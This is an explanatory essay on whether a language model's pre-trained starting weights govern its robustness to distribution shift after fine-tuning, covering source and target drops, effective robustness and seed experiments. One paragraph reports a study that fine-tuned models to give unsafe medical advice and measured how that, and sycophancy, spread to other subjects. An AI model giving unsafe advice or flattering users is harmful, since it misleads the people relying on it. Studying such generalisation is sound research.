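# Does the pre-trained initialisation determine how robust a fine-tuned language model is to distribution shift?

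## Pre-trained models, fine-tuning and changes in the input distribution

A language model is a neural network that predicts text, and its weights are the numbers that training adjusts. *Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) explains that most researchers have trained such networks in two stages since about 2018. In pre-training, the network learns to predict hidden or upcoming words across a very large body of unlabelled text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples that people have labelled for one task. It starts from the full set of pre-trained weights, which is called the initialisation. Fine-tuned models often do worse on text that differs from their fine-tuning data, and researchers disagree about how much of that drop in performance is due to the initialisation.

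A typical starting point is RoBERTa, which Facebook's researchers released in 2019. They hid random words in more than 160 gigabytes of English text, including encyclopedia articles, literary works and web pages, and trained the network to guess them. To turn RoBERTa into a classifier, an engineer adds a small output layer, called the head, which takes the network's final vector for a passage and returns a score for each class. Fine-tuning starts with random weights in the head and RoBERTa's pre-trained weights in the rest of the network.

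A firm might have several thousand book reviews labelled positive or negative and want to classify airline reviews, for which it has no labels. It could fine-tune a pre-trained model on the book reviews and then apply it to the airline reviews. *PERL* (Ben-David, Rabinovitz and Reichart, 2020) lists three differences between product reviews and airline reviews: the airline reviews discuss services rather than goods, are more recent, and are more often negative.

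*DAdEE* (Bajpai and Hanawal, 2024) reports scores for this pairing with two initialisations, BERT (Google's 2018 model) and its successor RoBERTa. After fine-tuning on book reviews, BERT classified 84.5% of airline reviews correctly and RoBERTa 84.6%. On reviews of kitchen appliances, RoBERTa led by three points, 90.4% to 87.4%. When the models were fine-tuned on DVD reviews instead, RoBERTa also led on airline reviews, by 84.8% to 80.7%. The benefit of the newer initialisation therefore seems to depend on both the fine-tuning data and the target data.

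Both models are small and old by the standards of 2026. That is partly why so much of the evidence rests on them. Studying initialisation takes many runs, and Bajpai and Hanawal's averaged under ten minutes each on a single desktop graphics card. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), large-scale pre-training has generally improved robustness over earlier architectures, but modern language models remain vulnerable to many shifts in deployment, and long inputs and multi-turn conversations are among the hard cases.

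### Domains and kinds of shift

Researchers use the word "domain" loosely, for text that shares a topic, genre, style or medium, and domains can overlap. Gururangan and colleagues found that the 10,000 most frequent words in a sample of product reviews and the 10,000 most frequent in a sample of news had 40% in common. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) formally defines a domain as a joint distribution P(X, Y) over inputs X and labels Y. For example, X could be the text of a review and Y the label "positive" or "negative". A domain shift occurs when the source domain, which supplies the fine-tuning data, and the target domain, on which the model then runs, have different joint distributions.

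The joint distribution factors as P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X), so either factor can change, or both. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), which classifies over 400 papers, uses "covariate shift" for a change in P(X) alone, "label shift" for a change in P(Y | X) alone, and "full shift" for a change in both. Moving from book reviews to airline reviews changes P(X), because airline reviews mention legroom and lost luggage, which book reviews rarely do. It also changes P(Y | X), because a one-line review that reads "totally unpredictable" is probably praise for a thriller but a complaint about an airline. Other authors use "label shift" for a change in how common each class is, which Calderon and colleagues call prior shift and try to keep out of their benchmark by balancing the classes. Ben-David and colleagues likewise drew 1,000 positive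 and 1,000 negative airline reviews for their labelled set, so the surplus of complaints in the raw data does not affect their test scores.

The source of the target data matters as much as what changes in them. In a natural domain shift, such as the one from books to airlines, people wrote the texts for their own purposes and nobody selected them to make a model fail. Researchers build challenge sets to expose a weakness. Two well-known ones, HANS and ANLI, test natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. HANS contains sentence pairs on which superficial cues, such as shared words, lead to the wrong answer. ANLI contains examples that researchers collected in rounds, each time looking for ones that fooled the current models. An adversarial input, in the narrow sense, is an existing example that someone has altered, for example by swapping letters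 or synonyms, until a particular classifier gets it wrong. The dispute over initialisations concerns natural shifts and challenge sets; resistance to adversarial inputs is a separate problem.

The same model can do well on text from new genres and badly on challenge sets. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's OPT models on 128 examples from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The 30-billion-parameter version scored 96.1% on other SNLI pairs and 86.0% on MNLI, which poses the same task with text from other genres. It scored only 58.8% on HANS and 53.0% on ANLI, both challenge sets on which guessing yields 50%. Every model they tested did badly on at least one of the datasets. Calderon and colleagues consider challenge sets helpful for diagnosis but argue that such sets overstate how fragile models are in ordinary use.

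The pre-training corpus adds a third distribution to the source and the target. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) represents it as a weighted mixture of many sources, α₁P₁ + α₂P₂ + … + αₘPₘ, from which the model moves to a downstream distribution Q. Airline reviews, for example, may well be in that mixture. The pre-training data can therefore include a target domain that is missing from the fine-tuning data, in which case a good score on that domain may owe more to earlier exposure than to general robustness. This is hard to rule out. Boglioni and colleagues tested whether the test sets had appeared in their models' pre-training data, and most of the tests were inconclusive.

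### How the weights move from their starting point

An initialisation shows its effects only through some method of adaptation, and methods differ in how far they let the weights travel.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the network, including the new head. Linear probing trains only the final layer and freezes the rest. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) also freeze the pre-trained weights but add a small trainable correction to some of the weight matrices, so a matrix W becomes W + BA, where B and A are narrow. For a 768 by 768 matrix and a correction of rank 8, this means training 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. In-context learning changes no weights. The user places a few labelled examples in the prompt before the review to classify, and the model continues the pattern. Prompting with instructions but no examples is usually called zero-shot use. Calderon and colleagues point out that,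 with prompting, the source domain is the domain of the examples in the prompt.

Some forms of fine-tuning keep the output layer from pre-training instead of adding a new head. The engineer phrases the task as text and trains the model to produce the answer as a word. Boglioni and colleagues did this with low-rank adapters.

The training method can matter a good deal even when the starting weights are nominally the same. Ben-David and colleagues froze BERT during task training and trained a small convolutional classifier on top of it, which is similar to linear probing. They got 72.1% from books to airlines, while Bajpai and Hanawal report 84.5% for BERT with ordinary fine-tuning. The two studies differ in other respects, so the twelve-point gap does not measure the effect of freezing alone, but it is still a reason not to treat a score as a property of the initialisation by itself.

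### How two initialisations can differ

"Does the initialisation matter?" is really a family of questions, because two sets of starting weights can differ in at least seven ways.

| The two starting points differ in | What the comparison asks |
|---|---|
| Random weights or pre-trained ones | Does any pre-training help on the target domain? |
| Pre-training seed | Does chance in pre-training leave a lasting mark when corpus and method are the same? |
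| Pre-training corpus | Does it matter which text the model met, and how much of it? |
| Size | Do more parameters help, given the same text? |
| Length of pre-training | Do more steps of the same training help? |
| Further training on one domain | Does a move towards one kind of text help there, and what does it cost elsewhere? |
| Earlier fine-tuning on another task | Do skills from one labelled dataset carry over to the next, or do its shortcuts? |

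An answer in one row is weak evidence about the others. For example, pre-trained weights might beat random ones by a wide margin on airline reviews even if it makes no difference which of two pre-trained models the firm downloads. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, mostly make the comparison in the top row, with image classifiers. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, study the row below it. They pre-trained 278 small models on synthetic data and varied only the seed, the random number that fixes both the weights before pre-training and the order of the data. Anyone can pick another corpus or size by downloading another model, but whoever pays for the pre-training chooses the seed.

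Few comparisons of published models stay within one row. RoBERTa shares BERT's architecture but was trained on about ten times as much text and with a different procedure, so the three-point difference on kitchen reviews reflects the combined effect of these changes. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) had the same problem when they compared over 350 models in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*. They note as a limitation that the architectures were not pre-trained on the same corpus, so to study size they compared BERT models only with other BERT models, and GPT-2 models only with other GPT-2 models.

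Fine-tuning has its own random seed, which sets the randomly initialised head and the order of the labelled examples. Differences caused by this seed could be mistaken for effects of the pre-trained weights. When Gururangan and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa with five seeds on a small dataset of citations in computer science papers, the scores averaged 63.0 with a standard deviation of 5.8. On such a dataset, a single run from each of two pre-trained initialisations would show very little about how they differ.

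The last two rows of the table cover models that someone has already specialised. A domain-tuned initialisation has been trained further on unlabelled text from one domain, using the same word-guessing method as pre-training. *Adapt or Get Left Behind* (2019) uses a notation with separate slots for the domains of the further training, the labelled data and the test, which can differ. For example, a firm might train BERT further on unlabelled airline reviews, fine-tune it on labelled book reviews and test it on airline reviews. Ben-David and colleagues raised their 72.1% to 79.5% with further training of this kind, on unlabelled text from both domains. The firm could also start from a model that someone else had tuned to medical papers. A task-tuned initialisation has already been fine-tuned on another labelled dataset, so it retains whatever regularities helped there, including any that fail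 on airline reviews.

### Four views, and two claims to keep apart

Four views of what determines robustness run through the literature.

- The pre-trained weights decide: the internal representation that a model forms in pre-training sets the limit on what fine-tuning can achieve outside the source domain.
- Performance on the source domain predicts the rest: fine-tuned models that score alike on the source score much alike on the target, whatever weights they started from.
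- The answer depends on the kind of shift: a pre-trained start helps with inputs unlike any in the fine-tuning data, but does not cure a bias that the model picks up from those data.
- Fine-tuning decides: the way in which training on the source alters the weights, for instance while a random head is still settling, determines how much of the starting point's robustness survives.

Some of the disagreement arises because "the initialisation matters for robustness" can mean two things. It can mean that the initialisation affects accuracy on the target domain. Few people dispute this, and it may be all that a firm sorting airline reviews needs to know. It can also mean that, among models with equal accuracy on the source domain, those from some initialisations do better on the target domain. This second claim is contested, and researchers test it with effective robustness, the amount by which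 a model's target score exceeds what a baseline trend across models predicts from its source score.

For example, one classifier might score 90% on held-out book reviews and 82% on airlines, while another, from a different initialisation, scores 94% and 86%. The firm should use the second. But if models generally gain about one point on airlines for each point on books, the second classifier's lead on airlines is what its lead on books would predict. In that case, its starting weights have made it more accurate but not more robust in the contested sense. If it had scored 90% on books and 86% on airlines, it would have been more robust in that sense.

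Real results are usually harder to interpret. Calderon and colleagues fine-tuned large versions of RoBERTa and of DeBERTa, a later model from Microsoft, on six review domains that include books and airlines. When training and test reviews came from the same domain, RoBERTa averaged 95.8 and DeBERTa 96.2 on the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Across domains, the averages were 92.8 and 94.1. DeBERTa's lead therefore grew from 0.4 points to 1.3. This does not necessarily mean that DeBERTa is more robust, because half a point is harder to gain at 96 than at 93, and without a trend across many models we cannot tell how large a cross-domain lead to expect from a small same-domain one. Bajpai and Hanawal's comparison is even less informative because it lists only cross-domain scores. RoBERTa is three points ahead on kitchen reviews, but we cannot tell whether it would keep that lead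 over a BERT classifier that matched it on books.

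## How robustness is measured between a source and a target domain

A cross-domain score, such as BERT's 84.5% when fine-tuned on book reviews and tested on airline reviews, needs to be compared with the same model's score on book reviews. It also needs to be compared with the score that the same pre-trained weights would reach on airline reviews if fine-tuned on airline reviews instead.

Calderon and colleagues give these scores two-letter names, in which the first letter stands for the training domain and the second for the test domain:

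- SS: train on the source, test on the source (books, then books)
- ST: train on the source, test on the target (books, then airlines)
- TT: train on the target, test on the target (airlines, then airlines)

The source drop is SS − ST, the target drop is TT − ST, and the in-domain difference is SS − TT. If we subtract TT from the source drop and add it back, we get

SS − ST = (TT − ST) + (SS − TT)

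so the source drop equals the target drop plus the in-domain difference. The in-domain difference has nothing to do with transfer, because each of its two models faces the domain it trained on. It mostly reflects how hard the two domains are. If airline reviews are full of sarcasm, even a model with plenty of airline training data may score lower on them than a book model scores on books, and the source drop includes that shortfall.

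To measure the source drop, the firm needs a few hundred labelled airline reviews as a test set, while the target drop also requires thousands more as training data. If the firm had that many, it would probably not use book reviews at all. Calderon and colleagues therefore treat the source drop as the loss that practitioners observe and the target drop as a more theoretical quantity.

### Four patterns

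Each of the two drops can be positive or negative, which gives four patterns. Calderon and colleagues illustrate them with three imaginary domains. A model trained and tested on the same domain scores 90 on the first, 80 on the second and 70 on the third.

| Pattern | SS | TT | ST | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | 90 | 80 | 75 | 15 | 5 |
| Observed | 90 | 70 | 75 | 15 | −5 |
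| Unobserved | 70 | 90 | 85 | −15 | 5 |
| No challenge | 70 | 80 | 85 | −15 | −5 |

A researcher who computes only the source drop cannot tell the classic pattern from the observed one, since the model loses 15 points in both. Training on the target would have raised the score by five points in the classic case but lowered it by five in the observed case. The unobserved pattern is easy to miss in practice because the model scores higher on the new domain than on the old one. The firm has no reason to suspect a problem, although training on target data would have improved the score further.

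A negative target drop looks odd because it means a model trained on the source domain does better on the target domain than a model trained on the target domain itself. Calderon and colleagues explain this with mathematics problems. A model trained on elementary problems may solve the warm-up questions in a graduate-level test, while a model trained only on graduate-level problems may never learn the basics. Conversely, a model that can solve graduate-level problems can probably handle elementary ones as well as a model trained on them. Small drops can also change sign by chance, since scores vary between random seeds.

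### Drops across seven tasks

Calderon and colleagues measured both drops on more than 14,000 domain shifts, using 12 fine-tuned models and nine prompted ones. For each of seven tasks, they took labelled data from five or six domains and used every domain as both source and target. The average SS therefore equals the average TT, so the average source drop equals the average target drop, and the choice between the two measures matters only for particular shifts. Among fine-tuned models, the classic pattern was the most common and covered more than half of the shifts in most tasks.

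The average drop varied widely between tasks. In aspect-based sentiment analysis, a model finds the features a review mentions, such as a laptop's battery or a restaurant's service, and judges the reviewer's opinion of each. On this task, RoBERTa-large averaged an F1 score of 73.3 within domains and 49.4 across them. In question answering, it averaged 82.0 within domains and 81.7 across them.

Differences in vocabulary do not explain this contrast, since the question-answering domains were slightly further apart (0.30) than the aspect-based ones (0.27) on a standard measure of how much word frequencies differ. A likelier reason is that the question-answering domains are all topics within Wikipedia, and finding an answer in a passage takes much the same skill whether the passage is about history or technology. People praise different features in a laptop and in a restaurant, so the aspect-based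 model has to produce different outputs in each domain. The aspect-based model also had only about 2,000 training examples per domain, against 9,000 for question answering.

Calderon and colleagues used R², the share of the variation in one quantity that another accounts for, to estimate how much of a drop comes from moving to a harder domain. In question answering with fine-tuned models, the in-domain difference accounted for 75% of the variation in source drops between pairs of domains, but only 14% of the variation in target drops. In aspect-based sentiment, the figures were 27% and 12%. A large source drop in question answering is therefore mostly a sign that the target topic is hard, while difficulty explains much less of the source drop in aspect-based sentiment.

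These percentages can be high even when the target drop is large. The source drop consists of the in-domain difference and the target drop, so the in-domain difference will account for most of the variation in the source drop whenever the target drop stays roughly constant. As Calderon and colleagues point out, a high R² does not mean that the target drop is near zero.

They nevertheless prefer the target drop when a researcher can report only one measure, because it is the steadier guide to the average. Since each domain serves equally often in both roles, SS and TT have the same variance, and the definitions then give

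Var(source drop) − Var(target drop) = 2 · [Cov(ST, TT) − Cov(ST, SS)]

The source drop therefore varies more if and only if the cross-domain score (ST) follows the difficulty of the target more closely than that of the source. This held in all seven tasks. In question answering, ST had a rank correlation of 0.68 with TT and −0.06 with SS. They object to challenge sets because unusually hard targets tend to produce large source drops even if transfer itself lowers the score only slightly.

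Averages can hide large drops in individual domains. RoBERTa's average drop in sentiment analysis was three points, but its worst target drop was almost 20. Calderon and colleagues also changed the question-answering data so that the share of unanswerable questions varied between domains, from 5% to 40%. The average drop for large RoBERTa rose only from 0.3 to 0.5 points, because shifts to easier domains offset shifts to harder ones, but its worst source drop rose from 6.0 to 13.7. In another experiment, they froze the table that turns words into vectors while fine-tuning the smaller RoBERTa for sentiment analysis. The average cross-domain score rose by only half a point, but the worst target drop fell from 19.2 to 13.0.

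A weak model can also have a small drop. On a subset of three domains per task, Calderon and colleagues compared the best fine-tuned model with models that saw four labelled examples in the prompt. In aspect-based sentiment analysis, the fine-tuned model fell from 74.4 in-domain to 47.2 across domains, while OpenAI's GPT-4 fell only from 51.0 to 47.9, so the two were about equally good across domains. In ordinary sentiment analysis, GPT-4 scored higher across domains, at 94.7 against 91.7. Orca-7b, a small open model, lost under two points on that task, mainly because it started from a lower score, and finished more than 12 points behind the fine-tuned model across domains.

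### Shifts in real user prompts

The same idea can apply to chatbots, whose users ask about anything and whose answers rarely have a single correct label. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, introduced a framework for this called LENS. They took the English prompts from WildChat, a collection of a million real queries to OpenAI's models, and divided them by month, type of user and region to build 192 pairs of training and test distributions. They then fine-tuned three base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on each of 27 source datasets, for 81 models in total.

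For each source-target pair, Seegmiller and Preum also fine-tuned an "oracle" from the same base model on prompts from the target group. The source-trained model and the oracle answered the same 100 target prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. One model trained on months 0 to 3, for example, lost 53% of its comparisons on prompts from month 7 and tied 15%. Across all settings, the source-trained models lost 73% of comparisons on average. They lost 88% when the source and target were different user groups, defined by how early people joined and how often they wrote.

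These figures are shares of comparisons lost, so a 73% loss rate does not mean that answer quality fell by 73%. Two equally good models would each lose about half of the comparisons, or fewer if there were ties. If the judge always slightly preferred the oracle, the other model's loss rate would be 100%. The results are strong evidence that training on the target group's prompts helps, but they do not measure how much it helps.

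The comparison between user groups or regions resembles a target drop because it scores a source-trained model against a target-trained one on the same test. In the comparison over time, the oracle instead trains on all months up to and including the target month, so the loss rate reflects the value of adding fresher data to old data. LENS has no counterpart to the source drop. Because each model is compared with an oracle built from the same base model, we cannot tell from the loss rates alone which base model gives the best answers after a shift.

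### Effective robustness

We cannot tell from either drop how large a loss to expect from a model of a given quality. Effective robustness accounts for this expected loss by comparing each model with the trend across many others. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) introduced the measure for image classifiers in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*.

In the notation of later work, the formula is

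effective robustness = target accuracy − Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which turns any number into a proportion between 0 and 1, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. This rescaling, called the probit transform, stretches the ends of the accuracy scale. The step from 90% to 99% becomes more than four times as long as the step from 50% to 59%, which suits the fact that gains are harder to come by near the top. Taori and colleagues used a similar function, the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)).

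To find a and b, a researcher tests a set of baseline models on both domains, rescales the scores and fits a straight line through the resulting points. Suppose this gives a = 0.9 and b = −0.48 for the shift from books to airlines. For a model that scores 90% on books, the calculation is 0.9 × 1.28 − 0.48 = 0.67, and Φ(0.67) is 0.75, so the baseline predicts 75% on airlines. If the model actually scores 79%, its effective robustness is four percentage points.

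The probit transform sends scores of 0% and 100% to minus and plus infinity, so these scores must be adjusted first. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) replaces k successes out of n with (k + 0.5)/(n + 1), so that 100 out of 100 becomes 99.5%.

The choice of baseline models affects what the result means. Taori and colleagues used 78 image classifiers trained on the standard ImageNet photographs without any special measures for robustness. Awadalla and colleagues fitted their baseline to fully fine-tuned language models, all of which had started from pre-trained weights. A model above the second baseline is more robust than the usual fine-tuned model, but we cannot tell from this whether pre-training helped. We would need a baseline of models that started from random weights.

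A model can also have high effective robustness but poor accuracy. Taori and colleagues found that classifiers trained to resist adversarial inputs were on average 6.7 points above the trend on a test of small changes between video frames. But among ResNet-50 networks, this training lowered accuracy on the changed frames by 8.5 points on average. They therefore recommend also measuring relative robustness, the change in target accuracy that an intervention causes. A useful intervention should improve both effective and relative robustness.

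### Why models often lie on a line

Effective robustness is informative only if the baseline models lie close to their trend. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that image classifiers often do. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a straight line on the probit scale accounted for 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected version of the test set. On satellite images from later years, the figure was 98.4%. Longer training or more training data moved a model along the line but not above it.

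Miller and colleagues also describe a simple setting in which such a line must appear. Two classes of inputs form round Gaussian clouds in a space of d dimensions, with centres at μ and −μ and standard deviation σ. A linear classifier whose weight vector θ has length 1 then has a source accuracy of Φ(θ·μ/σ). In the target domain, the centre moves to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the standard deviation becomes γσ. Substituting these values gives

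Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + (β/γσ) · (θ·Δ)

The slope α/γ is the same for every classifier. Only θ·Δ, which measures how far the classifier's weights θ point in the direction of the shift Δ, can move a classifier off the line. Source data contain no information about Δ, and two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so θ·Δ is close to zero for a classifier trained only on source data.

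Miller and colleagues note that pre-training data may contain information about the shift, in which case a pre-trained model can lie above the line formed by models without pre-training. In their experiments, classifiers pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or satellite images were more accurate on both source and target, but stayed on that line. On wildlife camera photographs, the pre-trained classifiers followed a different line from models trained from scratch. Miller and colleagues suggest that the classifiers had learned from ImageNet to handle varied camera angles, which would help with new wildlife cameras but not with satellite images, which are always taken from directly overhead.

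Some evidence suggests that similar lines describe how fine-tuned language models behave. Mukherjee and colleagues trained five models to give unsafe medical advice, among other things, and measured how often they then gave unsafe advice on subjects such as cooking. For each of the 14 pairs of domains in their main analysis, the rates lay close to a line on the probit scale, with R² of at least 0.9. Predictions for a model left out of the fit were less accurate, with a median R² of 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy, so a close fit to known models is not always enough to predict a new one.

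### When the line fails or misleads

For some shifts, accuracy on the source domain doesn't predict accuracy on the target domain well enough to give a usable line. Miller and colleagues tested classifiers that look for tumours in tissue samples on images from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. We could still fit a line to such data, but a model's distance from it would be a poor measure of robustness.

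A close linear fit between source and target accuracy can also be a problem. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many benchmarks show accuracy on the line because their shifts do too little to disrupt spurious correlations, which help on the source and fail elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model that learned to recognise collapsed lungs partly from the chest tubes that doctors insert after the diagnosis. If the target hospital's images also show chest tubes, a model that relies on them will do well on both tests and fall on the line with the other models. If the target images come from patients without tubes, better source accuracy may go with worse target accuracy.

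Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on such cues, and show that source and target accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation when these conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined do have such a correlation, so they conclude that these benchmarks are misspecified, meaning that the benchmarks cannot test what researchers use them to test.

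This is a strong objection to reading the line as proof that models have learned no shortcuts, but a weaker one to using effective robustness for one particular shift. If the firm will receive airline reviews, a line fitted to book and airline scores is a reasonable guide to the scores it should expect on them, whatever cues the models use. The same line may not hold for the firm's next target.

Accuracy on the line can hold for a target domain as a whole but fail for groups of similar examples within it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the target test sets of common benchmarks for such groups and found them. A model could have average effective robustness on airline reviews and still do unexpectedly badly on, say, those that complain about refunds.

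Errors in the training labels can reverse the trend between source and target accuracy. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, fine-tuned more than 400 pre-trained image classifiers on satellite photographs in which the region was a misleading clue to the label. With clean labels, source and target accuracy rose together. When they corrupted labels at random and trained until the models fitted every training example, the models with higher source accuracy had lower target accuracy. This happens because a model can fit a wrong label only by using irrelevant details of the image. These details do little harm on the source, but they change on the target and cause wrong predictions.

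The reversal required both the misleading clue and the memorised errors. When Sanyal and colleagues kept the models from memorising all the errors, by stopping training early or constraining the models, the correlation was positive again, though weaker than with clean labels. In their simulations, more data made the problem worse, because a larger dataset with the same error rate contains more errors to memorise. They did not test on text, but language models that make many passes over a small, carelessly labelled dataset could plausibly meet the same conditions.

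The choice of source test is probably the most awkward problem when comparing initialisations. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared image models trained on ImageNet with others trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the source test, but the ImageNet models appeared more robust when a YFCC test was used instead. A model tends to score poorly on a source test that does not match its training data. This lowers the target score predicted for it, so its actual target score looks impressive.

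Their remedy is to predict target accuracy from both source tests at once, fitting a plane instead of a line. On one CIFAR-like target, this cut the apparent advantage of ImageNet models over the baseline from 3.9 points to 0.6. The method assumes that the two training distributions are closer to each other than to the target. A model trained further on airline reviews before being tested on them violates that assumption, because its extra training data come from the target domain.

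All of these measures also need labels for the target test set. Without them, researchers can estimate target accuracy from how often pairs of models agree, as in *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), or reweight the labelled source examples to resemble the target texts. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) point out in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* that reweighting can correct only for differences that the model's representation of the text captures. For instance, it misses a change in who wrote the reviews if the text gives no sign of it. They therefore calculate a worst-case bound on performance, which widens as the assumed influence of the missing information grows.

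### An invented comparison of three starting points

Suppose the firm can start from any of three initialisations when it fine-tunes on book reviews: a general model, the same model further trained on unlabelled book reviews, or the same model further trained on unlabelled airline reviews. All the scores in this table are invented. The last column uses the invented baseline from above, with a = 0.9 and b = −0.48.

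| Initialisation | SS | TT | ST | In-domain difference | Source drop | Target drop | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 90 | 80 | 75 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 0.0 |
| Tuned to the source (books) | 94 | 80 | 77 | 14 | 17 | 3 | −5.1 |
| Tuned to the target (airlines) | 89 | 86 | 79 | 3 | 10 | 7 | 5.6 |

The airline-tuned start is the most robust and the book-tuned start the least robust when measured by source drop. Target drop exactly reverses this ranking. Both calculations are correct because the two drops measure different things.

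The source drop is how far the score in the target domain falls below the score we measured on our own data. It matters to a firm that has promised its customers the accuracy it saw in development. The book-tuned start has the largest source drop, even though it is more accurate than the general model on both books and airlines, because the extra training raised its score by four points on books and only two on airlines.

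The target drop measures how much we would gain by fine-tuning on labelled airline reviews instead. The gain would be three points with the book-tuned start, which may not justify the cost of labelling, and seven with the airline-tuned start. Further training on airline text raised ST by four points and TT by six, so the target drop grew even though the model became better at airline reviews.

Calderon and colleagues' preference for the target drop carries over only partly to this question. Their argument concerns one model across many pairs of domains, where the main problem is that some targets are harder than others. Here the pair of domains is fixed and the initialisation varies, and both reference scores, SS and TT, vary with it. A smaller drop of either kind can therefore come from a worse reference score, so it is safer to report all three scores than either drop alone.

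If the firm only wants to choose a model for airline reviews without labelling any, it should compare ST and choose the airline-tuned start. Effective robustness addresses the more theoretical question of whether a start does better on the target than its source score predicts. The airline-tuned start scores 5.6 points higher than predicted. But it was already trained on a great many airline reviews, so this result alone is no reason to expect the same advantage on hotel reviews.

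## The view that the pre-trained weights decide

A classifier trained on a few thousand labelled book reviews could treat an airline review in many ways, because many settings of the network's weights would classify the book reviews equally well. With one setting, the classifier might respond to a reviewer's general tone, and with another, mostly to words such as "gripping" and "dull". The two could score the same on held-out book reviews, but the second would be of little use on complaints about lost luggage. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem underspecification. The same training data, architecture and training method can produce more than one model, and these models can behave very differently on new kinds of input.

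Some people think the pre-trained weights determine whatever the fine-tuning data leave open about a model's behaviour. Fine-tuning changes the weights step by step until the model fits the labels, so it tends to stop at a solution close to where it began. Suppose a model is fine-tuned to tell praise from complaint in book reviews. If its pre-trained representation already separates the two for any product, fine-tuning only has to attach the labels. Otherwise the model has to learn the distinction from book reviews alone, and what it learns may work only for books. Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove a limited version of this for linear classifiers, where fine-tuning never changes the part of the weights that has no effect on the outputs for the fine-tuning data. D'Amour and colleagues conclude from experiments that pre-training alone can "bake in" more or less robustness.

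*Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) directly tests this kind of selection. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa models on sentences that fitted two rules equally well, one about grammar and one about the surface of the text, then checked which rule each model had adopted. They also ran controls to make sure that the models represented both features, since a preference means little if a model can learn only one of the rules. Models with more pre-training data leaned more towards the grammatical rule, but this preference emerged only after a great deal of pre-training.

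On this view, the fine-tuning data still matter. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) summarises work by Lovering and colleagues, who found that a feature's influence on a fine-tuned model can be predicted from how easy the feature is to extract after pre-training and how much evidence for it the fine-tuning data contain.

### 278 models that differ only in their seed

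Yang and Park's comparison of pre-training seeds provides the most detailed evidence for the view. Repeating a real pre-training run hundreds of times would cost too much, so they built a small artificial world of 5,175 cities. The model is pre-trained on seven geometric tasks, with statements such as "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728", which gives the distance between two cities identified only by number. The model is never given the cities' coordinates, so it has to infer their locations from their relations to one another. The network has six layers and represents each token with 128 numbers, compared with 12 layers and 768 numbers for the standard BERT.

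Fine-tuning then teaches a new task. Given four cities, the model must output the signed angle between the line from the first to the second and the line from the third to the fourth. An answer counts as correct if it is within 10 degrees of the true angle. Each fine-tuning example uses four cities from the same group, either the Americas or the rest of the world. The target test uses the same cities and the same task, but mixes the two groups within an example.

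Yang and Park pre-trained 278 of these models, whose final pre-training losses all lay within a 5% band. After fine-tuning, the median model answered 89% of new same-group questions correctly. On mixed-group questions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. A model that always gave the most common angle would score 10%. Yang and Park count a model as generalising at all only if it scores above 20.5%, and 216 of the 278 did not. Only 15 reached 30%. These are each model's best scores at any point during fine-tuning. A firm without labelled target data could not tell when a model was at its best, so it should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

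Pre-training loss predicted the outcome poorly. Of the 27 models with the lowest loss, only two were among the best 15. Yang and Park also fine-tuned 266 runs from checkpoints with the same held-out loss. Accuracy still ranged from 8% to 45%, and the models ranked much as they had at the end of pre-training, with a correlation of 0.84.

A seed sets both the random starting weights and the order of the data, and either might make it lucky. Yang and Park recombined the starting weights and data orders of ten seeds and pre-trained a model for each new pairing. A seed's original score predicted neither how well its starting weights did with other data orders nor how well its data order did with other starting weights. A seed's luck seems to depend on the combination, so nobody can save a good set of starting weights and reuse it with different data.

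### How to divide the variation between the two seeds

Part of the spread might come from the fine-tuning seed instead. To separate the two sources, a researcher can fine-tune several checkpoints (saved sets of pre-trained weights) with several seeds each, then compare the variation between checkpoints with the variation between runs from the same checkpoint.

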